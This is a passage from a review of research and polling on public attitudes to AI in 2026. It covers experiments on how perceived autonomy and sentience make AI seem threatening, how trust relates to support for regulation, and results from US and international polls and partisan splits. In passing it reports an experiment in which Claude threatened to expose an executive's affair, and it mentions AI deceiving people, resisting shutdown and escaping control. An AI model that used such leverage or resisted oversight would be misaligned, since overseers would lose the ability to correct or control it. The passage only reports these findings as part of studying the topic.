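Even these small effects needed an extreme contrast. People who read that Corion could never turn itself on rated its autonomy at 12 out of 100, while those who read that it acted completely independently rated it at 75. National opinion moves much less. The AIMS mind perception index rose only about 3 points between 2021 and 2023. If perceived threat grew in the same proportion as in Experiment 1, a 3-point rise would increase it by about 0.01 standard deviations. A change in beliefs about AI as a whole may have a larger effect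 than a change in beliefs about one office assistant, but the effect would have to be many times larger to be noticeable.

Sentience had a less consistent effect. It raised perceived harm in Experiment 2, where the description did not mention autonomy. People in that experiment who read about a sentient Corion also assumed it was much more autonomous. In Experiments 3 and 4, which told people whether Corion was autonomous, sentience made no significant difference. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience is threatening mainly when it leads people to infer autonomy, and an exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 supported this.

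*Suspicious of AI?*, by Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, linked how autonomous people perceived AI to be with how threatening they found it and how far they believed conspiracy theories about it.

This need not conflict with Gray and Wegner's finding that a computer able to feel was more unsettling than one able to plan. They measured unease, and a person can find a computer that feels hunger creepy without expecting it to hurt anyone. The story about Corion's working day may also have made a difference, because it presents the assistant as the victim of an unfair boss, and sympathy for a sentient victim may offset some of the fear.

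### More mind and less threat in the 2023 survey

In Pauketat and colleagues' report on the 2023 supplement, the answers form two clusters. People who felt threatened by AI also tended to think it could endanger humanity and to support bans. People who saw more mind in language models tended to trust AI, feel positive emotions towards it and care about how it is treated. People who held the views in one cluster more strongly tended to hold those in the other less strongly.

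This is the opposite of what the chain predicts, partly because of how the researchers measured mind. Their index averaged all 14 capacities in the supplement, including friendliness and human-safe goals. Someone who rates a language model highly on these two is more or less saying that it is safe, so it would be odd if they also felt threatened.

The self-direction group, which covers power-seeking and self-chosen goals, comes closest to the autonomy that made Corion threatening. Higher ratings of that group could be associated with more fear, even though higher scores on the full index are associated with less. Pauketat and colleagues left that question to future research. The data are public, so it would be easy to check.

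The correlation also does not show what causes what. Pauketat and colleagues note that seeing a mind in AI might reduce fear, or that fear might stop people from seeing a mind. Exposure to AI could also lead people both to see more mind in it and to fear it less. People with more exposure tend to see more mind in AI, and in the same survey they trusted it considerably more (a correlation of 0.49) and saw slightly less risk in it (−0.11).

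### Does seeing a mind lower trust?

In the survey, people who saw more mind in language models trusted AI more. This counts against the other account, in which people who see a mind in AI trust it less and so want it regulated.

Colombatto and colleagues studied what people do as well as what they report. Their 2024 survey included a 40-question quiz on which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, and it was right only 62% of the time. Participants switched in 58% of the cases where it contradicted their first answer.

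People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were more likely to switch their answers to follow its advice. Among those who saw almost no capacity for feeling in it, people who rated its intelligence 10 points higher on a 100-point scale switched about 3 percentage points more often. People who saw more capacity for feeling in ChatGPT switched slightly less than others who thought it equally intelligent. The researchers suggest that an emotional AI may seem biased or unpredictable, and therefore a poor source of facts.

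Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness correlated only weakly with switching (−0.10), and the data gave strong evidence against the common worry that people who think a chatbot is conscious will rely on it more. Yet the more conscious people thought ChatGPT was, the more they said they trusted its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25).

Reported trust is probably the better guide to views on regulation, because surveys of policy preferences rely on self-reports too. If so, trust works against any tendency for people who see more mind in AI to want more oversight of it, because they also tend to trust it more, and people who trust AI more usually want less regulation.

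These results concern trust in ChatGPT's answers to questions such as the population of Colombia, which is very different from trust that AI will not harm society. The researchers expect feelings to matter more when people ask for advice on relationships or mental health. People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, so the weak negative links may reflect who those users are more than what they believe about its mind.

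### Fear, distrust and support for regulation

The link between perceived threat and support for regulation is much stronger. Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 supplement to predict support for two kinds of policy. One was slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The other was banning smarter-than-human artificial general intelligence, data centres large enough to train such systems, and sentient AI. They measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements, the three about threat and one that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

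The standardised coefficients in the table show how much support differs, in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on the predictor but alike on everything else in the model. All the models also adjust for characteristics such as age, gender, income, education and politics.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, trust only | Slowing AI, trust and risk | Bans, trust only | Bans, trust and risk |
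|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Not included | 0.49 | Not included | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support. On a seven-point scale, a person one standard deviation more worried than another scored almost a point higher on support for bans and about three-quarters of a point higher on support for slowing AI. Demographics and exposure to AI explained 6–8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

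Once the model included perceived risk, the link between distrust of AI companies and support for slowing AI halved, and the link between distrust and support for bans disappeared. People who distrust the companies may want bans because they think AI is dangerous in those companies' hands. They may also want to slow AI down for other reasons, such as a belief that companies put profit before safety, which was part of the measure of distrust.

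Bullock and colleagues write that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but the raw correlations in their paper point the other way. People who said they trusted governments more in connection with AI were less supportive of slowing it down (−0.28) and of bans (−0.20), because they also tended to trust AI companies (0.68) and the technology (0.62). Trust in government goes with more support for regulation only when the model compares people with similar levels of trust in companies and technology. The measure in the table also leans towards confidence that regulation can work, since two of its three questions are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the direct question about trust, both coefficients in the full model fell to 0.08.

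One survey also can't show that fear causes support for regulation. Some of the questions overlap so much that a link is almost guaranteed. For example, anyone who agrees that AI is likely to cause human extinction has an obvious reason to support a ban on AI smarter than humans. Bullock and colleagues also warn that the questionnaire's focus on risk and safety may have steered people's answers. However, they cite some experimental evidence from Heinrich and Witko (2024), who found that presenting automation as a threat to jobs increased support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology.

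Perceived risk also predicts support for oversight outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive of regulation. Trust in technology firms and trust in government made no significant difference there. That may be because the studies measured different outcomes. Someone who trusts an AI company may oppose slowing it down but have no objection to rules in general. The studies also differed in countries, year and measures of trust, so the role of trust is much less certain than that of perceived risk.

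None of Bullock and colleagues' models included mind perception, even though their paper's title refers to digital minds and the same respondents had rated language models on 14 mental capacities. Researchers elsewhere have focused on other explanations. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, which covered Germany and Spain, tested socio-economic characteristics, beliefs about AI's economic effects, openness to innovation, altruism, and attitudes to risk and the future. It is therefore unknown whether seeing a mind in AI predicts support for regulation among people who feel equally threatened by AI and trust it equally. Bullock and colleagues' data could answer this for the United States in 2023.

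### Why Corion did not change views on bans

Describing Corion as autonomous did not significantly raise support for bans in any of the four experiments. Experiment 4 was large enough to make an effect of more than about 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. Support should have risen if autonomy makes AI seem more harmful and people who see more harm support bans. People who perceived more harm did tend to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 across the experiments.

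The chain may still hold, because an effect shrinks at each step. In Experiment 1, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.51. If that correlation were entirely causal, support for bans would have risen by about 0.14 (0.28 × 0.51). It rose by 0.12. An experiment would need about 1,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, and this one had 254. By the same calculation, the expected effect in Experiment 4 was only 0.06, which would take more than 8,000 participants to detect. The results therefore fit either a tiny effect or none, and in both cases the chain would explain little of why so many people want AI regulated.

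The findings on sentience are more puzzling. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4. Pauketat and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. Experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT's release, when the news was different. It also explicitly labelled autonomy and sentience as separate things, which may have clashed with participants' own idea of sentience. When Experiment 4 removed the labels, neither the decrease nor the original increase appeared. Averaging the three results by sample size gives an effect of −0.01 or −0.02, which is close to zero, although an average can hide real differences between the experiments.

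Pauketat and colleagues also combined all their results in a meta-analysis, where sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 against 0.70). This is weak evidence that sentience matters more for policy, because only 6 of the 42 effects in that average concern bans. The largest effects are on ratings of Corion's own mind, which the descriptions were meant to change.

The questions about bans were also a narrow test of support for oversight. They covered global bans on developments such as sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans, which have little to do with an assistant that does calculations and summarises information. A participant alarmed by an autonomous Corion might want companies to test it, or to let users switch it off, without seeing any reason to ban enhanced humans. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who read about autonomous robots became more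 supportive of halting robotics research. That policy applied to the kind of machine they had read about, which may explain the different result.

### Human-like language and warnings

Critics worry that phrases such as "the AI thinks" distort public debate, including debate about policy. Hou and colleagues tested this between January and May 2026 with 815 US adults from Prolific, none of whom had a background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. For 718 of them, the articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. About half of these readers saw human-like wording. For example, they read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

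The researchers compared the results using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none, or the reverse. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes.

| Outcome | How many times more likely the data are if wording has no effect |
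|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 |
| Responsibility of the developer | 6.4 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 7.3 |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 8.0 |
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.2 |

This is moderate evidence against an effect as large as the researchers expected, which they set at one-eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point question. The Bayes factor depends on that choice, and the data provide much less evidence about smaller effects. For the articles on language models alone, the Bayes factor for loss of control was inconclusive (1.9).

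The remaining 97 participants read articles warning of AI's dangers. Their opinion of AI's effect on society then fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, while readers of the neutral articles became slightly more positive about both. The evidence was very strong on both measures, so the study could detect a change of opinion when there was one.

The warnings probably also made people more worried about losing control of AI, although the researchers' test of this was inconclusive. They asked people to rate different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI, were harder to agree with. Average agreement therefore fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among people who read the warnings, compared with about 0.35 among those who read neutral articles on language models.

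The warnings presented AI as both dangerous and human-like, so they don't show that danger changes minds while human-like description does not. They described AIs that seek power and an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. A reader could easily have concluded that AI has aims of its own. That would fit the Corion experiments, in which AI seemed harmful because of its autonomy.

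The study also did not measure how much mind people saw in AI or whether they wanted safety testing, and the chain depends on both. When participants described a conversation with a chatbot in their own words, those who had read the human-like articles showed no clear sign of using more human-like language than the others, so the articles' wording may never have changed how they thought of AI. On safety testing, the study asked only how well it works. Someone who loses faith in testing may want stricter rules because they think companies' checks are not enough, or may give up on testing altogether.

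### Slower effects

Participants in the Corion experiments and in Hou and colleagues' study answered in a single session. Hou and colleagues point out that human-like language could have a larger effect on people who encounter it for months or years, and that even a small effect could matter across millions of readers. Their participants were all English speakers living in the United States, and were younger overall than the country's population.

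Chatbot use may change people's beliefs about AI consciousness slowly. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot's warmth affected belief in AI consciousness after four weeks of conversations, but not a month after a single conversation. In a trial of that length, researchers could also ask participants how threatening they find AI and what rules they want for it.

US trends do not suggest that a large, slow effect has already occurred. Perceived threat was higher in 2026 than in 2021, but average ratings of AI's emotions and feelings were about the same in both years, so a growing belief in AI feelings cannot explain the rise. A growing belief in AI autonomy might explain it, but the main AIMS waves do not measure that belief.

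## How much oversight does the public want, and does it affect politics?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down and companies to meet outside safety standards, but far fewer want development to stop. Support for a ban on sentient AI, which surveys have tracked the longest, rose from 58% in 2021 to 69% in 2026. There is much less evidence that these views decide votes.

### From safety standards to bans

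Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, at a time of alarming news. A researcher had just left Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down together (Landymore 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The answers may therefore show more worry than usual.

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, had the strongest sample because it used a probability-based panel. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About a quarter thought the pace was right. Two other September polls asked what should happen next. One was Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other was an online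 poll of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First ran for Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The figures on bans come from the AIMS survey.

| Measure | What respondents supported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Companies must meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% | Quinnipiac University, 2026 |
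| Slowing | US companies should slow down | 47% | Quinnipiac University, 2026 |
| Stopping for now | They should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University, 2026 |
| Pausing | AI is "good enough", and a pause would reduce the risks | 48% | Politico poll in The Express Tribune, 2026 |
| Banning smarter-than-human AI | A ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 63% | AIMS supplement, 2023 |
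| Banning sentient AI | A ban on creating it | 69% | AIMS main wave, Sentience Institute, 2026 |

A ban on smarter-than-human AI got 15 points more support than a pause, even though a pause is a milder step. Much of the gap could come from how the questions were asked. Politico's respondents could also choose to continue development because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Of those respondents, 31% chose that option and about a fifth chose neither side. AIMS respondents were only asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a ban, and the researchers left out people with no opinion when they calculated support. If the Politico result is calculated the same way, support for a pause is 61% (48% out of the 79% who took a side), almost the same as for the ban.

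Offering a middle option lowers support for stopping. Quinnipiac gave people four choices, including slowing down, and only 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Some of the 48% who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Pauketat and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the 2023 supplement.

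People can believe AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to do anything about it. In May 2026, 71% of Americans said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%, but the two pollsters recruit respondents differently, so the gap doesn't show that worry fell over the summer.

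Support for regulation in general is higher. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 40% considered it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% considered it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But an earlier Fox News poll found voters divided over who should be in charge. Men and people aged 65 or over preferred Congress, while women and younger voters thought the tech industry should monitor its own creations. A person who wants the industry to police itself could still call regulation urgent, so the combined 77% doesn't measure support for a particular law.

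Survey questions about testing AI often describe what the tests are for. AIPI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked about government experts testing the most advanced models before release, and told respondents that the tests would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Few people would oppose checking for those. The answers could be very different if the question were about tests for political bias or wrong medical advice.

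### Five years of opinion on sentient AI

The AIMS survey has asked about banning sentient AI since before ChatGPT's release. In the 2023 supplement, the statement was "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." The table lists the main waves apart from two other samples, which Pauketat and colleagues and the institute collected separately.

| Survey | Support for a ban on sentient AI |
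|---|---|
| Main wave, 2021 | 58% |
| Main wave, 2023 | 62% |
| Main wave, 2024 | 66% |
| Main wave, 2026 | 69% |
| Supplement, 2023 | 69% |
| Prolific sample, 2024 | 57% |

The 11-point rise across the main waves is about three times the margin of error for such a change. Each step of 3 or 4 points could be chance on its own, but all of them were increases.

Mixing the samples would hide this trend. The 2023 supplement and the 2026 wave both show 69%, and the 2024 Prolific figure is slightly below the 2021 figure. The supplement's figure is 7 points higher than the main wave's from the same year, probably because the supplement focused on risk.

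Support for the ban on sentient AI grew, although belief that such AI already exists hardly changed. Agreement with the statement doesn't show whether supporters fear sentient AI or want to spare it suffering. Most respondents would also give up nothing under a ban, since the chatbots they use are not sold as sentient.

Many people seem to want humans to stay in charge of AI, whatever it turns out to be. The Sentience Institute reports that 85% of respondents in 2026 wanted AI to be subservient to humans, and one described AI as "something that is not human to be controlled by humans". In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found no clear link between this view and either fear of AI or moral concern for it. So people who don't fear AI, or who care how it is treated, may still think it should obey humans.

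### A tool, a product or an agent

People who support the same measure may have different problems in mind. Each of these three ideas of AI would justify oversight, but with different rules.

| Idea of AI | What could go wrong | Measures that follow most directly |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that people or companies misuse | A criminal uses it for an attack, or an employer uses it to replace staff | Rules on use, protection for workers, limits on companies' power |
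| An unreliable product | It makes a harmful mistake while working as intended | Testing, safety standards, human review of decisions |
| An agent that escapes control | It acts on its own against people's wishes | Pauses, limits on capability, reliable ways to shut it down |

Americans are more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Respondents had to choose one, so some who chose misuse may also fear autonomous agents. In the September CBS News poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

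Distrust of companies is even more common. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging AI's use. Of those asked, 78% said the companies wanted to replace human workers, and 78% said the companies wanted more power for themselves. But 71% also said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% said they were trying to make people's tasks easier, so many respondents must have thought the companies had both selfish and useful aims.

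Fear of companies and fear of runaway AI can also overlap. In the 2023 supplement, 23% of people trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, and 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of it. Someone could easily believe that AI will escape control because a company rushed its release, and would then fit both the first and third rows of the table.

People's views on AI making decisions reflect the idea that it is an unreliable product. Three-quarters of Americans consider AI incapable of making ethical decisions, according to an Economist/YouGov poll described in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer, 2026). In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, some high-stakes decisions drew more support when AI would only help a person decide than when it would decide alone. About 8 in 10 people in the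 AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many may have taken this to mean that AI should assist people rather than decide alone, as when a doctor checks its diagnosis, though others may have been thinking of a rogue machine.

Safety standards may be the most popular measure because people can support independent checks for different reasons. Some fear negligent companies, some have seen a chatbot make mistakes, and others fear a rogue agent. They might disagree about what the checks should cover.

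Questions about extinction also do not measure whether people think of AI as an agent. In the Politico poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The question did not specify how AI would destroy humanity, so a respondent could have been thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus.

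Many people also know little about what AI systems can do by themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, found that just under half of US adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer could accurately assess its ability to resist being shut down. Yet half thought advanced AI would very likely cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Much of the support for safeguards must therefore come from people with only a vague idea of how AI could escape control.

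Polling on AI oversight hardly touches on AI feelings. Going by the Associated Press's description, none of the government priorities that AP-NORC's respondents rated was about AI consciousness or suffering. Pollsters choose these lists, so the omission partly reflects what pollsters consider important. An open-ended question about why people want AI regulated would show how often they bring up AI consciousness or feelings unprompted.

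### Jobs, children and data centres

Jobs come up more than any other everyday concern. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a March poll, reports that 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs. In the same month, more Americans wanted government policy to restrict AI than to promote it. People who expected fewer jobs were more likely to choose restriction, which CBS News (2026) calls a natural result of their views on jobs. This link is consistent with people seeing AI as a tool that employers misuse, and they need not believe that AI has aims.

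People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. When YouGov (2026) asked about the jobs that respondents and their families depend on, the answers split almost evenly between very worried, somewhat worried, slightly worried and not worried at all, though YouGov notes that some respondents may not depend on a job. An earlier YouGov poll found that about two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

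Polls differ on which age groups worry most. Quinnipiac found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs, while CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Younger adults were less concerned than older ones about the pace of development in YouGov's May poll but more concerned in AP-NORC's September poll. The differences between age groups are probably too small, or depend too much on the question, to support a claim about any one generation.

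*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes Associated Press interviews with some of AP-NORC's respondents. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most concerned that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines kill people. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare assignments, wanted the government to protect children, teenagers and privacy. Interviews cannot show how common these concerns are, but Theusch's answers show that one person can fear both job losses and a machine uprising.

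Privacy may deserve more attention than it gets. In an April Fox News poll, 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped (Balara, 2026). Voters were almost evenly divided on whether AI hurt (30%) or helped (26%) their own lives.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, have become a separate source of opposition. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, argues in *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) that opposition to data centres is even more overwhelming than fear of extinction, and calls them "two distinct channels of opposition". This is a commentator's reading, and he doesn't analyse whether the same people hold both views. The distinction matters for policy because a resident who objects to a data centre's effect on the local area may be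 satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere, but that wouldn't reassure someone who fears what the computers inside will do.

### Outside the United States

Americans and Europeans are more sceptical of AI than people in many other regions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys conducted in more than 30 countries between 2024 and 2026. In most of these countries, a majority thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, though nervousness was growing. People in Southeast Asia were the most optimistic about AI and had the most trust in their own governments to regulate it.

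Trusting a government to regulate AI is different from wanting stricter rules. Still, the Southeast Asian results show that confidence in regulation can go with enthusiasm for AI. In the United States, many people want regulation but doubt both AI companies and the politicians who would write the rules.

Britons seem closer to Americans in their worries about the economy. In a 2025 survey of more than 3,700 British adults commissioned by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, 38% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity (Milmo, 2025, *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*). The institute concluded that the government should convince the public of AI's benefits. The same figures could also support an argument for more oversight, because they do not show whether the public's worries are mistaken.

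### Does support survive a cost?

Support for oversight remains high when pollsters mention that it could slow AI development. Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred faster development with mistakes along the way.

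Neither question is a hard test of support for oversight. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so they would see a slowdown as a benefit. The Axios question also gave both options a downside, and few people would choose the one that involved mistakes. A stronger test would ask whether people would accept higher prices, lower pay or a later cure for a disease they have.

The main political argument against slowing down AI is that China would gain an advantage, and President Donald Trump gives this as his reason for opposing a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly under half of Americans considered competing with China highly important in the government's approach to AI, while about 8 in 10 said the same of human control. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. Stewart, the teacher, rejected the argument that the United States must do something because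 China is doing it.

These ratings suggest that the argument about China has limited appeal, but respondents could call both goals important. AP-NORC did not ask them to choose between a slower American industry and a Chinese lead. Support for a slowdown might fall if pollsters presented that choice, or if China announced a military use of AI.

In the Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause. At least 15% therefore saw such a risk and still did not choose a pause. Perhaps some doubted that a pause would work. Others may have ticked "moderate" without thinking of it as a real chance that everyone would die.

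### Party differences

The apparent gap between the parties depends on the question. The table combines AP-NORC, the Politico poll and two more September surveys. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious people think AI's risks are. The Politico rows compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Trump.

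| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The partisan gap is smallest on safety against innovation, where large majorities in both parties gave the same answer. Republicans and Democrats also gave similar weight to human control and to protecting workers in the AP-NORC poll. They disagreed more about the pace of AI development, how serious the risks are, and how much priority the government should give to the environment. A politician could therefore find bipartisan support for safe AI in general but lose some of it by proposing a pause.

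University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), based on a survey of US adults, describes AI as an issue that is not polarized, as did the university's 2022 report. But liberals have quickly become more concerned than conservatives that AI could end humanity. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and stayed about the same among conservatives (45% and 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

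Liberals may have become more worried because of what AI can now do, although conservatives saw the same news. Liberals may also have come to associate AI with Trump, who promotes it. In *Trump and AI*, 86% of Democrats disapproved of his AI policy. Neither survey can separate these explanations.

Republicans are much less sure about Trump's AI policy than about his presidency overall. In the same poll, 77% approved of how he was handling the presidency and 23% disapproved. On AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Those undecided Republicans could move towards Trump's position if AI became a bigger party issue, or away from it if they lost work to AI.

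The "not sure" option also explains a conflict between polls. Only 19% of likely voters in *Trump and AI* approved of Trump's AI policy, while 31% of adults in AP-NORC's poll approved of how he was dealing with AI. Leaving out those who were not sure raises the 19% to 27%, which is much closer to AP-NORC's figure.

Neither party has gained most people's trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Even among each party's own supporters, only about half thought their party was better. A voter who wants stricter rules may therefore have no obvious candidate to support.

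### Broad but shallow, or hardening?

Public support for regulating AI may be shallow, because people can call regulation urgent in a poll without ranking it above rent, health care or immigration. A respondent who calls AI "extremely urgent" may give several other issues the same rating, so a high rating is weak evidence of where AI stands among voters' priorities. People's behaviour also suggests limited alarm. According to Rutgers University, the share of Americans who use AI for personal purposes rose from 45% in late 2024 to 68% in 2026. People can use AI and still want it regulated, as they do with cars, but someone who found AI intolerable would presumably use it less.

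Other evidence suggests that opinion is hardening. Support for banning sentient AI rose in every main AIMS wave listed above. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55% over about the same year. The late-2025 Fox News poll found 63% of voters extremely or very worried, up 7 points in two years.

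Some of these increases look smaller over a longer period. Gallup (2026) found that the share of respondents who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. Pew's measure of concern about AI has also stayed nearly flat since August 2023.

After the September warnings, Quinnipiac again asked how AI would affect daily life, and 53% expected more harm than good, slightly fewer than in March. Weeks of talk about human extinction had apparently not changed how people expected AI to affect their own lives. People may think about extinction and daily life separately, or the warnings may have reached mostly those who were already worried.

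The evidence that views have hardened is therefore strongest for support for banning sentient AI and for liberals' fear of extinction. Broad support for some kind of oversight is well established, but it is less clear how much people would give up for it.

### Votes and laws in 2026

AI became an issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres were a prominent issue in major races. In October, most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

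The autumn polls cannot show whether this changed any result, because respondents answered before the election. A candidate who opposed a data centre and won might have won without taking that position. To find out whether AI affected votes, researchers would need to ask the same people about AI before the election and about their vote afterwards, then compare people who had the same party loyalties but different views on AI. A local vote on a data centre would also be weak evidence of support for testing AI models.

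Federal policy has moved much less than public opinion would suggest. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing, Lawfare reported in October. Quinnipiac's respondents had supported making companies meet independent standards. Trump dismissed warnings about extinction in September, but in early November told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The public wanted more regulation during the campaign in which Trump softened his tone, but AI companies' leaders were also calling for a slowdown, so public opinion was not the only pressure on him.
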